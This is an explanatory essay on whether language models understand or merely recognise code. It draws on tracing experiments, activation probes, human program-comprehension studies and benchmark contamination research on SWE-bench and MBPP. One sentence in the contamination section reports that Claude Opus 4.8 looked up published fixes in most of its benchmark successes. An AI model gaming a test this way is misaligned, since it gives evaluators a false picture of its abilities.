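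Length hurts. Across 2,397 pairs of Python questions with identical code, moving to the longer input turned 528 right answers wrong and 147 wrong answers right. The natural explanation is that models trace the code and slips pile up. Suppose that a model has the same small chance of a slip at every step, and gets through a run with probability p. It gets through a run twice as long with probability p². The odds of an error then grow by a factor of

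(1 + p) / p

which is more than 2 whatever p is. The measured effect was nowhere near that. After adjustment for the model, the type of question and the amount of data the program held at its peak, doubling the trace raised the odds of an error by about 5%, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to an 11% rise. Differences between programs could be masking part of the effect. Even so, the models probably did not work through every pass of every loop.

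Models may not have needed to work through every pass of the loop. In the example, `ans` equals k(k + 1) after k repetitions of 01, so 501 repetitions give 501 × 502 = 251,502. A reader who derives that formula from the code has understood the loop better than one who works through all 1,002 passes. It is unclear whether models fail because they miss such shortcuts. In a small pilot on 12 difficult programs, GPT-5.6 Sol got 24 of 36 answers right without help and 26 of 36 when the prompt included a useful fact about the loop. When the model also had to show its reasoning, it got 24 right both with and without that fact.

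### What training on traces changes

If following code is a skill of its own, training should be able to improve it separately from other programming skills. Meta's *CWM* project, which trained models on recorded executions, tested this in 2025 with four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. All four had the same amount of training, but each used different data for the last seventh of it. The researchers then tested the models on both halves of CRUXEval and, after further fine-tuning, on SWE-bench Verified, in which a coding agent has to fix 500 real problems reported on GitHub. Scores are percentages.

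| Data added late in training | Output prediction | Input prediction | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three kinds | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Proposed code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and Python traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Code changes, traces and records of agents at work | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Adding traces raised the output prediction score from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the SWE-bench Verified score barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%.

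Training can improve a model's ability to write programs without improving its ability to predict their output, and the reverse has also been found. Gu and colleagues found that WizardCoder 34B, a version of Code Llama with extra training on text from stronger models, solved 73.2% of the writing tasks in HumanEval, against 53.7% for the original, but was not significantly better at output prediction.

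Repairing software may depend mostly on other skills, such as finding the right file and using tools in the right format. An agent can also run the code, so it has less need to predict what the code will do. A less favorable explanation is that the model learned to trace as a separate exercise and did not use that skill when fixing bugs. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because an 8-billion-parameter model that fixes fewer than one problem in five may lack too many other abilities for better tracing to help.

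A high score for output prediction is weak evidence that a model will do well at maintenance work. Skill at repairing software is just as weak as evidence that a model can predict output, because the model may be running the software to repair it.

The full 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on CRUXEval when it reasoned in ordinary language, 87.7% when it wrote out an execution trace line by line, and 66.6% when it answered directly. About 97% of the states recorded in the traces matched the real ones exactly. The low consistency that Chen and colleagues found in 2024 is therefore not a fixed property of language models. However, these traces follow Python's ordinary rules, so they don't test whether the model can trace a program under formal rules supplied in the prompt.

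The same researchers also tested whether models can tell if a program ever stops, the question raised by the faulty greatest-common-divisor function. They used 230 Python programs, half of which run forever on some input. To get credit for saying that a program might not stop, a model had to name an input on which it was still running after five seconds. CWM scored 37% when it answered immediately, below the 50% it would have scored by saying that every program stops. With reasoning, it scored 94%. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from another developer, also improved from 49% to 94%.

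No finite trace can show that a program will never stop, so a model has to do more than imitate traces to tell that it won't. It has to identify a property of the loop as a whole, such as a value that never changes. Both models did well on this task.

### Looking for program state inside a model

All of this evidence concerns what models write. Researchers can also look for a program's state in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a small separate model, called a probe, to read one particular fact from those numbers. If a probe can read a robot's position from the activations, the activations contain that information in some form.

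Jin and Rinard used probes to recover the intermediate grids from their small model of robot programs. Given new pairs of starting and final grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time. Jin and Rinard recorded its activations as it wrote each command, then trained the probes to recover the direction the robot was facing, its distance from the start and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. Average accuracy ranged from 63.2% for the simplest probe to 82.3% for the most powerful. Over the second half of training, probe accuracy rose along with the share of correct programs.

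A probe can predict the robot's position from a model's activations even if the model hasn't computed it, because the probe is also trained. The activations might hold only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far, and a capable probe could learn from its training examples what "turn left" does and compute the position itself.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the model's activations held only a list of commands, which the probe had learned to interpret, by changing what the commands meant. In one version they swapped left and right turns. In another they gave all five commands new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. They reran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to find the resulting states in the original activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn to interpret it equally well under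 either set of rules.

The new probes, which read the activations under altered rules, did worse. The middle-sized probe's accuracy fell from 79.1% under the real rules to 76.7% with the turns swapped and 66.7% with all the commands reassigned. So the activations fit the real meanings of the commands better than the altered ones, and the probe's own computation can't explain all of its accuracy. But the probe still gets two thirds of the answers right with all the commands reassigned, so the 12-point drop is better evidence of what the model itself represents than the 79.1% is. For the most powerful probe, the drop was only 6 points.

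Finding information in a model also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the information and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Jin and Rinard describe an earlier experiment that did this with a model trained on records of Othello games. Researchers edited the board position in the model's activations, and its next moves then fitted the edited board. Jin and Rinard's own experiment changed the rules for the probe and left the model unchanged.

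The setting is also very simple, since the robot programs have no loops, branches or variables. The model was writing programs rather than reading them. The result counters the strong claim that predicting text can never produce any representation of what a program does. It is much weaker evidence on whether a large model keeps track of `cnt1` in a contest program.

### A real skill can be narrow

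Someone can accept all these results and still deny that models understand programs in the way a maintainer needs. Their ability to predict outputs may be real but cover little beyond short runs of ordinary Python. The NetworkX routine in the October 2026 benchmark, one long function that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network, supports this view. GPT-5.6 Sol, with high reasoning, answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and every other model and setting got none right.

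That result does not support the template view either. The routine implements the network simplex algorithm, a textbook method, in a widely used public library, so models have had ample opportunity to become familiar with it. If recognising a program were enough to predict its behaviour, this should have been one of the easier cases.

A second sign of narrowness is the gap between predicting a program's output and working back from an output to an input. Gu and colleagues found in 2024 that models that scored well on output prediction also tended to score well on input prediction, as if both came from one ability. Trace training weakened that link, adding 29 points to the 8-billion-parameter model's output prediction but fewer than 6 to its input prediction. On small functions from real projects, the best model that Roy and colleagues tested found a suitable input only about 12% of the time.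 This matters in practice because a reviewer who suspects a fault has to find an input that exposes it.

Working backwards from output to input is harder for people as well. Multiplying two large primes takes a minute with pencil and paper, but recovering them from the product can take days, even though the person understands multiplication equally well in both cases. Weak input prediction therefore shows a limit on what a model can do with its knowledge of the code, but it is poor evidence that the model lacks that knowledge.

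Computing an answer also requires memory. To work out `text.rstrip("a")`, a model has to recall what `rstrip` does, and for many calls to library functions recall is nearly the whole task. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Reflective Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment*, accordingly place reasoning about code between recall and reasoning, and doubt that language models have a clear boundary between the two.

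## The view that recognition is part of understanding, as it is for human programmers

A third view treats recognition as part of comprehension, because understanding a program usually starts with recognising it. A programmer who sees the name `gcd` and a remainder guesses from memory that the function is Euclid's algorithm, then reads the code to check. A good answer needs both the guess and the check. Psychologists developed this account in the 1980s from experiments on people.

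### Hypotheses and beacons

Ruven Brooks published the best-known version in 1983. Tiemens (1989) explains in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension* that in Brooks's theory, a reader forms a first hypothesis as soon as they have any information about the program's purpose, and the program's name is usually enough. A broad hypothesis such as "this program produces invoices" leads to narrower ones, until one is specific enough to compare with the code.

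The reader then looks for beacons, visible details that typically indicate a particular structure or operation. The usual beacon for sorting is a pair of loops containing code that compares and swaps two items. Once satisfied, the reader counts those lines as explained and moves to the next hypothesis. The reader fully understands the program when every hypothesis has matching code and every line has an explanation. If a hypothesis or line is left over, the reader has to reinterpret the code or find a different hypothesis.

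Susan Wiedenbeck tested whether programmers pick out such lines by having them study a program briefly and then write down what they remembered. She assumed that people remember best what mattered most to their understanding. Experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the others, while novices recalled 13% and 30%. The novices' reversed pattern was not statistically significant, and Tiemens attributes it to novices remembering the program from the top, when many of the beacons were deep inside it. Experts sometimes remembered that the program sorted something but not which sorting method it used.

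Names work as beacons too. In *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) showed 45 programmers single lines of code, some of them from a greatest-common-divisor program, and asked how likely each was to come from a binary search. The programmers gave the highest rating to the heading, which contains the word `binarysearch`. They also rated `mid := (high + low) div 2` above `m := (x + y) div 2`, which is the same calculation with less helpful names.

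The most advanced programmers trusted the second of these lines less than the intermediate ones did. Crosby and colleagues suggest that the advanced programmers knew how many other programs compute the midpoint of two numbers. If so, part of expertise is knowing how reliably a cue identifies a program. In a second experiment, 30 programmers had to say which of three algorithms a line belonged to. Advanced programmers were right 66% of the time and intermediate ones 63%, but the advanced group answered faster.

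So a model that uses names as cues is doing what skilled people do. But beacons indicate what a program is for, not whether it works. The textbook and QuixBugs versions of Euclid's algorithm have the same name, the same test for zero and the same remainder. Only the later step, in which the reader accounts for each line, could reveal the fault. Brooks's theory doesn't specify how strict that step has to be, so a reader could correctly explain `gcd(a % b, b)` as "replace the pair with one that has the same divisors" and still miss the fault.

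### Plans, and code that breaks with convention

Soloway and Ehrlich proposed in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984) that expert programmers have two kinds of knowledge. The first is programming plans, which are stock fragments for common jobs. Pennington, in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986), gives the example of a counter, which has one line that sets a variable to its starting value and another that adds one to it. The plan for computing an average includes a counter. The second is rules of discourse, the conventions that programmers expect each other to follow. For example, if a variable's name is a word, the word should relate to the variable's purpose.

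Soloway's group tested this by removing a line from a program and asking programmers to fill it in without telling them what the program was for. Advanced programmers largely agreed on the line that the plan predicted, while novices' answers varied much more. The group also wrote versions that solved the same problem in an unusual way. For example, if a loop counts a list's end marker along with its items, starting the counter at −1 instead of 0 corrects the total but breaks the usual plan. Pennington reports that programmers found programs with disrupted plans harder to understand, though experts could resolve conflicts between cues that novices could not.

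People therefore do worse on code that works but departs from the familiar pattern, which is the effect that supporters of the template view look for in models. This drop alone can't show that a reader doesn't understand programs, since by that standard most professional programmers wouldn't either. The important questions are how large the drop is and whether the reader recovers from a wrong first guess.

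Later accounts kept both halves of the process. Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) list five features of a programmer's mental picture of a program, including the recognition of recurring patterns and a grounding in the program's text. Lakhotia (1993), in *Analysis of experiences with modifying computer programs*, found that Brooks's cycle of forming, testing and refining hypotheses fitted the author's own work on large programs written by other people, and explained why the author did better at this than students. This is one programmer's testimony, but it concerns real software, whereas most of the laboratory evidence comes from programs of a page or less.

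### What professional programmers understood first

Pennington's own experiments complicate the theory. If programmers understand code by recognising plans, they should grasp a program's purpose before its details. She tested 80 professional programmers, 40 in COBOL and 40 in FORTRAN, with about ten years of professional experience on average. Each studied eight 15-line fragments of software in daily use, spending four and a half minutes on each and answering questions along the way.

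The main measure relied on priming, the tendency to recognise an item faster just after seeing another that is closely linked to it in memory. One fragment computes average order sizes for a list of clients. An early line sets the total to zero, a line two lines later reads a record from the file, and a line inside the loop adds each order to the total. If plans organise memory, the line that sets the total is linked to the line that adds to it, because both help compute the running total. If the order of execution organises memory, the line that sets the total is linked to the line that reads the record, because they run one after the other before the loop.

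Programmers recognised a line 105 milliseconds faster, on average, when the line before it in the test came from the same stretch of execution than when it came from the same plan. Among the quarter who understood the programs best, the difference was 237 milliseconds. Their answers to the questions fitted this result:

| Subject of the question | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Single operations | 15% |
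| Order of execution | 21% |
| Flow of data between variables | 28% |
| Program states | 30% |
| What the program achieves | 34% |

Pennington concluded that programmers first divide a program's text into sequences, loops and branches, and work out its purpose afterwards. They recognised patterns quickly, but used a few general patterns rather than a library of thousands of plans.

In a second experiment, 40 of the same programmers studied a 200-line program for 45 minutes. When they summarised it, 57% of their statements described procedure and 13% described purpose. They then had up to 30 minutes to modify the program. Afterwards, they answered questions about purpose and data flow better than questions about the order of execution, so modifying the program had changed what they knew best.

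This is good evidence that people can build an understanding from the steps upwards, and that they often do for ordinary business code. It is weaker evidence about canonical programs, because Pennington's fragments came from working software and had no famous original to recognise. In the first experiment, the programmers also saw the fragments without documentation or surrounding code, so they had little on which to base the early hypothesis Brooks describes. Someone who sees a binary search labelled as such may well start with a hypothesis instead. The two results are consistent if skilled readers recognise what they can and trace the rest step by step.

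### Where people and models find code hard

If models read code as people do, they should find the same programs hard. In June 2026, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen tested this in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* by comparing models with 50 computer science undergraduates from their own earlier experiment. The students had predicted the outputs of 20 short functions, half in Python and half in JavaScript, each shown in one of five versions: the original, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one with flattened control flow, and one with both meaningless names and flattened control flow.

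Flattening cuts a program into numbered pieces and adds a variable that determines which piece runs next. Applied to Euclid's algorithm, it might give this:

```
def gcd(a, b):
    s = 0
    while True:
        if s == 0:
            s = 2 if b == 0 else 1
        elif s == 1:
            a, b = b, a % b
            s = 0
        else:
            return a
```

The function still returns 7 for 35 and 21, but a reader has to track `s` to see what order things happen in.

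Seven small open models released between 2023 and 2025, four of them reasoning models, did the same tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the students and three of the models.

| Version | All students | Most experienced students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | SmolLM3-3B (reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 40 | 64 | 45 | 16 |
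| Meaningless names | 39 | 44 | 64 | 44 | 23 |
| Misleading names | 38 | 56 | 52 | 34 | 12 |
| Flattened | 34 | 40 | 57 | 38 | 17 |
| Meaningless names and flattened | 31 | 38 | 56 | 33 | 20 |

The pattern in the models' figures is more informative than their exact values. The figures average over 21 kinds of prompt, some of which left almost no room to reason, so they understate what these models can do. They are also not direct evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

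Le and colleagues ranked the tasks by how often students got them right, did the same for each model, and compared the rankings with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the reasoning models, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, and for the other three, from 0.02 to 0.10. Phi-4 Mini, a reasoning model, matched the students' ranking most closely but got only 3 to 6% of its answers right, so a model's ranking can resemble the students' even when the model does poorly on the tasks.

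The agreement is real but modest, and it has more than one explanation. Reasoning models and students may approach the task similarly. But some programs take more steps than others, and those would be harder for anyone who follows the steps, whether or not they recognized the program first.

The models and the students differed most when names were misleading. DeepSeek's model dropped 12 points and SmolLM3 dropped 11, while the students as a group dropped only 2 or 3. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B was the only one of the seven models that also did better, and it rose only from 9% to 13%. Le and colleagues take the students' result as a sign that experts rely on structure instead of names.

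That reading rests on only a few answers. These "experts" were undergraduates who reported more experience than the others, and the published percentages imply that they got 17 of 42 answers right on the original code and 15 of 27 with misleading names. The difference could easily be due to chance. The reading also fits poorly with the binary-search experiments, in which advanced programmers treated names as the best evidence available. It is safer to conclude that misleading names hurt the two strongest models more than they hurt the students overall.

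The students' and models' effort also grew differently. The students took longer as soon as the helpful names disappeared, but flattening the code did not slow them further. The models generally wrote longer reasoning as the obfuscation became heavier. The students may have switched from guessing to careful reading at the first sign that the code was unfamiliar, but they may also just have stopped increasing their effort.

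### Complexity measures and model errors

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mächtle, Serr and colleagues, January 2026) seems to point the other way. It tested whether the measures that software engineers use to judge complexity also predict where models go wrong. Models saw a Python program, an input and a proposed output, and had to say whether the output was right. The wrong outputs were real results of the same program on other inputs. GPT-OSS 120B, a reasoning model, judged 96.0% of the input-output pairs correctly, while three smaller general-purpose models scored 73 to 74%.

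The researchers then computed about 300 properties of each question, such as code length and the number of loops and branches, and trained a program to predict from them whether a model would succeed. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The average was 0.63, even after the researchers kept only the most useful properties, and the predictive power came largely from code length. A second predictor, a small language model called UniXcoder, learned directly from the code, the input and the proposed output instead of these properties, and reached 0.86.

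Mächtle and colleagues infer that models follow regularities that differ from human reasoning about code. The experiment doesn't establish that, because no people took the test. Loops and branches are at best a rough guide to human difficulty because, according to the theory of beacons and plans, a programmer may find a long sorting routine easy if they recognise it and three unconventional lines hard. None of the complexity measures captured how familiar a program was. The June 2026 study did compare models with students, and it found some agreement.

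Some of the gap between 0.63 and the learned predictor's 0.86 probably reflects an ability to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, rather than a hidden pattern in how models process code. Llama 3.3 70B rejected about 96% of the wrong outputs but accepted only about 51% of the right ones, so most of its failures were on right outputs. (The paper labels the second figure as precision, but the model's overall accuracy of 73.8% fits only if that figure is the share of right outputs accepted.) A predictor that can identify right outputs can therefore predict many of these failures without any information about what makes code difficult. UniXcoder distinguished right from wrong outputs correctly 81.5% of the time when the researchers trained it for that task.

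### Checking the guess

The human experiments suggest that readers understand a familiar-looking program if they check their first hypothesis against the code and drop the hypothesis when the code contradicts it. This criterion doesn't depend on whether they used memory.

Recognition can make that check much cheaper, because a reader who knows why Euclid's algorithm works also knows what to look for:

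1. Does the function return the first number when the second is zero?
2. Does each call pass on a pair with the same common divisors?
3. Does the second number get smaller each time?

The QuixBugs version meets the first two conditions and fails the third. A reader can see this by checking which argument comes second, without a long trace. Someone who had never heard of the algorithm would have to work out the three conditions before checking them.

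A reader may misjudge an altered program by never examining the line that matters, or by examining it and explaining the conflict away. If c is the chance of noticing the conflict and d is the chance of then giving up the hypothesis, the reader judges the program correctly about c × d of the time, which is 45% when c is 90% and d is 50%. The same reader would judge the textbook version correctly nearly every time, since it contains no conflict to notice. The answers that Sobania and Farrag reported for the faulty function fit both failure and success. ChatGPT in early 2023 named Euclid's algorithm and called the code correct, while Claude Haiku 5.5 in November 2026 found the call that repeats.

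This criterion changes how to interpret extra errors on altered code that looks familiar. A reader who recognises routines but always checks them should lose no more accuracy on altered familiar code than on altered unfamiliar code. The same should be true of a reader who recognises nothing and traces everything, so accuracy can't distinguish the two. The number of steps might, because the reader who recognises the routine should need fewer when the code is familiar.

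A critic can object that a model may skip the check without giving any sign of it, and some evidence supports this. In a larger set of tasks without human participants, Le and colleagues compared models' confidence in their wrong answers when names were misleading and when they were meaningless, measured by the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. Average confidence fell on 26 of the 50 tasks and rose on the other 24. The length of the reasoning was not much help either. Tasks that drew long reasoning tended to have low accuracy, but once the researchers allowed for the task and the model, the reasoning behind wrong answers was not significantly longer than the reasoning behind right ones.

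Human programmers skip the check too. Tiemens notes that in Brooks's theory, readers can rarely think of many alternative hypotheses, so they tend to reinterpret the code to fit the one they have. For example, someone who sees a program print numbers in ascending order will go on believing that it sorts them, even after failing to find any code that does the sorting. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, warn that maintainers can misunderstand a program when they rely only on local clues, and that they usually work under pressure. After studying and modifying the 200-line program, even the better half of Pennington's professionals made many mistakes when they answered questions about it from memory. She had not measured their confidence, but she had the impression that some of those who talked while they worked were sure they had understood the program.

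This reply answers the claim that a skipped check proves a complete lack of understanding, but it doesn't help someone who relies on a model to review code and needs it to spot a fault in a familiar routine. That person needs to know how often the model skips the check, and whether people skip it less often. The June 2026 comparison can't show this, because none of its rewrites changed what a program does, so a reader who recognised the original function and never checked the code would still have been right. A direct comparison would give people and models the same familiar routines with new faults in them, and count how often each sticks to the first guess.

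## Do high scores depend on having seen the test?

The narrowest version of the template view is that a model has memorised test items and their answers. Researchers have shown that recent models remember parts of at least one major coding benchmark, but it is harder to show how much of a model's score comes from that memory.

A model may have seen an exact copy of a test item in training, or it may have seen a semantic duplicate. A semantic duplicate poses the same problem in different words or code, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while a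 function in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, calls itself on each inner list. The two have little text in common, but a model can learn to do the exercise from either one.

A model may also score well because it was trained on many similar tasks, though not on the test itself. JetBrains Research (2026) warns that a good score on SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software, may reflect skill with that particular workflow rather than broad coding ability. This kind of training doesn't give the model the answers, so it's a weaker reason to distrust a score than having seen an exact copy of the test.

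### What models remembered of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier set and kept 500. Each problem comes from an issue that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see.

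In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, and the first has nothing to do with memory. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited 138 problems that its reasoning model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

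- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description left out. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other problems but none of these would score about 84%, so the best models may already have been close to the highest achievable score.

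Faulty tests also make memory more valuable when they require an arbitrary name that a model can't work out from the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, a web framework, added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

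To check more widely for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task and limited how long those models could reason. GPT-5 was given the description, the official fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. Other models graded the replies and checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models could reproduce the fix or specific details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI published one strong example from each model.

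| Model | Information in the prompt | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Task number and part of a sentence from the description | The method to change and the new condition, `if username is None or password is None` |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task number and the subject of the issue | The file, the method, the four lines that the fix removed and the comment above them |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Task number only | Details of the description and the fix, including a new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers |

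Claude's four lines were in the project before the fix, so the model could have learned them from any older copy. Gemini's reply is harder to explain without exposure to the fix itself.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's reply as the exact fix, but the model put the new condition a few lines too early. If the username is missing, Django looks for another identifier, such as an email address. The official fix checks for a missing username after that step, while GPT-5.2 put the check before it. With GPT-5.2's version, nobody could log in to a site that passes email addresses this way. The model remembered the line but not the step that has to come before it. However, it was answering without the file and might have placed the line correctly if it had seen the code.

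Three examples don't show how common such memories are. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and two other models. People revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and judged whether its replies contained details it had not yet received. Each model recalled such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and reproduced parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

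The lower figure is safer, because the higher one includes tasks on which the model named only the right file or function, which a model can often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models recalled up to 76% of file paths from SWE-bench, but adds that they also got up to 53% right for files outside the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases. It later withdrew that advice too. An audit in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have been passing some of the broken tasks. Some tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Agents can also find answers without remembering them. Jain's *Reward hacking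 is swamping model intelligence gains* found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the published fix in 63% of its successes.

### Comparing tasks a model could and could not have seen

Even if a model can recall a fix, it may be able to work it out without memory. One way to measure how much memory adds to a score is to compare the model's results on tasks from before and after its cutoff, the date its training data ends. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) describes how LiveCodeBench makes this possible. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems from programming contests and filters them by release date, so researchers can limit a test to problems newer than the model's training data.

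A sharp drop in a model's score on problems published after its training cutoff suggests contamination, but the newer problems may be harder. A second model with a later cutoff can serve as a control. If its score stays level across the first model's cutoff, the problems probably didn't get harder at that point.

Studies that look only at a bug's age have found little connection between age and agents' success. *DDBench* (2026) tested agents on faults in distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines, and found that success did not depend on how recent a bug was or how popular its project was. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a similar test, the correlation between an issue's age and agents' success at locating the faulty code ranged from −0.11 to 0.06 across 13 configurations. However, age is a rough guide to whether a model saw a bug in training, because an old bug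 and a fairly new one may both predate the training cutoff.

*DistDebug-Bench* also tested GPT-5.4 on 66 known bugs without showing it any code. With access to the code, the model identified 76.0% of the relevant files and 46.7% of the relevant functions, more than it did from memory with any version of the prompt, so it got much of its answer from the code.

Comparing successful fixes with the published ones gives only limited evidence of whether a model is recalling them. On *DDBench*, 44 of 204 successful fixes shared no line with the official one, and *SWE Atlas* (2026) also found much less overlap than copying would produce. But Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker* that a model can reason its way to the same fix, or remember the idea and write it differently.

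Wu and colleagues look for contamination in two steps instead. They first test whether a model has seen a project at all. They choose snippets that recur in the project, are rare elsewhere and are hard to guess from context, then show the model the beginning and see whether it produces the next word. If P₀ is the chance of a hit in a project the model has never seen, the chance of at least k hits in n attempts is

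p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

With P₀ = 0.1, for example, 6 or more hits in 20 attempts would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The second step checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's cutoff. If so, a training set that included the project probably included the fix. On three models with known training data, the method distinguished contaminated from clean tasks with an AUROC of about 0.9.

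When Wu and colleagues removed the contaminated tasks from two benchmarks, the top ten entries' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than a fifth of their original value. The effect shrank from 40% for models from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models generalise better, but the remaining tasks may also no longer have been clean. Their method treats a task as clean if later edits had removed the fix by the cutoff, but some newer training sets include every past version of a file and so would still contain the fix.

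Chen, Yang and colleagues changed names, layout and wording without changing what the software did. This lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On tasks written after the models' release, the same changes did not lower scores, although the agents took more effort to solve them. If the changes had just made tasks too hard, scores on the new tasks should have fallen too. This is better evidence that the models depend on familiar material than recall alone would be, because it connects familiarity to success.

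### Equivalent tasks in the training data

All these methods could miss semantic duplicates. In a February 2026 study, Spiesberger and colleagues searched for them directly. This was possible because Olmo 3's developers publish its training data. The researchers took a 1% sample of the text from the main stage of training and all the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes altogether. A model turned each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar content. For each test item, the researchers took candidates from the closest 0.1% of passages, and Gemini 3 Flash judged up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets.

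All the MBPP exercises had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a contest site. Some of these matches could be false, because the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had labelled as non-duplicates, and each problem had hundreds of candidates. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs to reduce this risk. The MBPP result is more reliable than the CodeForces one because about 40% of the closest passages for MBPP were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could explain.

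Ordinary filters missed most of the duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. Some exact copies also got through. Olmo 3's training data contained at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed this error.

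The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the MBPP exercises they used and tested it on both halves and on HumanEval, a separate benchmark. The model could not run code. Scores are percentages.

| Extra training data | MBPP, half used for training | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
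| Similar texts that were not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Exact copies raised scores mainly on the exercises that the model had seen, as would be expected from memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised scores about equally on both halves, and the HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points. With semantic duplicates, the model seems to have become better at writing short Python functions in general, rather than memorising answers. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

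The paper mainly claims that semantic duplicates produce "shallow generalization", meaning gains on unseen items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. The evidence comes from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Training on duplicates of half the items raised accuracy from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, while scores on a second set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. But guessing would score about 24% on those puzzles, so they may be too hard for the model to reveal an improvement.

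Those experiments used high concentrations of duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that in real training data, about 4 in every 10,000 examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise. When they mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary data at that rate, three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than versions trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the version without duplicates getting worse during training.

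Semantic duplicates can raise scores even when they appear in training data at realistic rates, and removing exact copies doesn't prevent this. For programming, though, the experiment gives no clear reason to call the gain shallow.

### Disturbing the test item

Another method needs no access to the training data. A small change to a test item should make a model's performance collapse if the model has memorised the item, but performance should decline gradually if it has learned the underlying skill. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, April 2026) used this method to test eight open code models from 2023 and 2024 on 19 datasets. None of the eight was a reasoning model.

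They made five increasingly altered versions of each item, by rephrasing a task's description or renaming more and more of a program's variables. A model answered each version three times. With sⱼ for its average performance at level j, its sensitivity to the changes is the largest drop from one level to the next:

sensitivity = maxⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₊₁)

The paper treats high sensitivity as a sign of "memorization advantage", the extra performance a model gets on material it has seen. StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, and far lower on other datasets. Across all the models, sensitivity was 0.4 to 0.7 for writing tests for code and below 0.3 for summarising code.

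Sensitivity was surprisingly low on two datasets that researchers had long suspected of contamination. On Defects4J, a collection of 854 bugs from Java projects, it was 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other repair datasets. On CVEFixes, which pairs publicly catalogued security flaws with their fixes, it was below 0.1 for every model.

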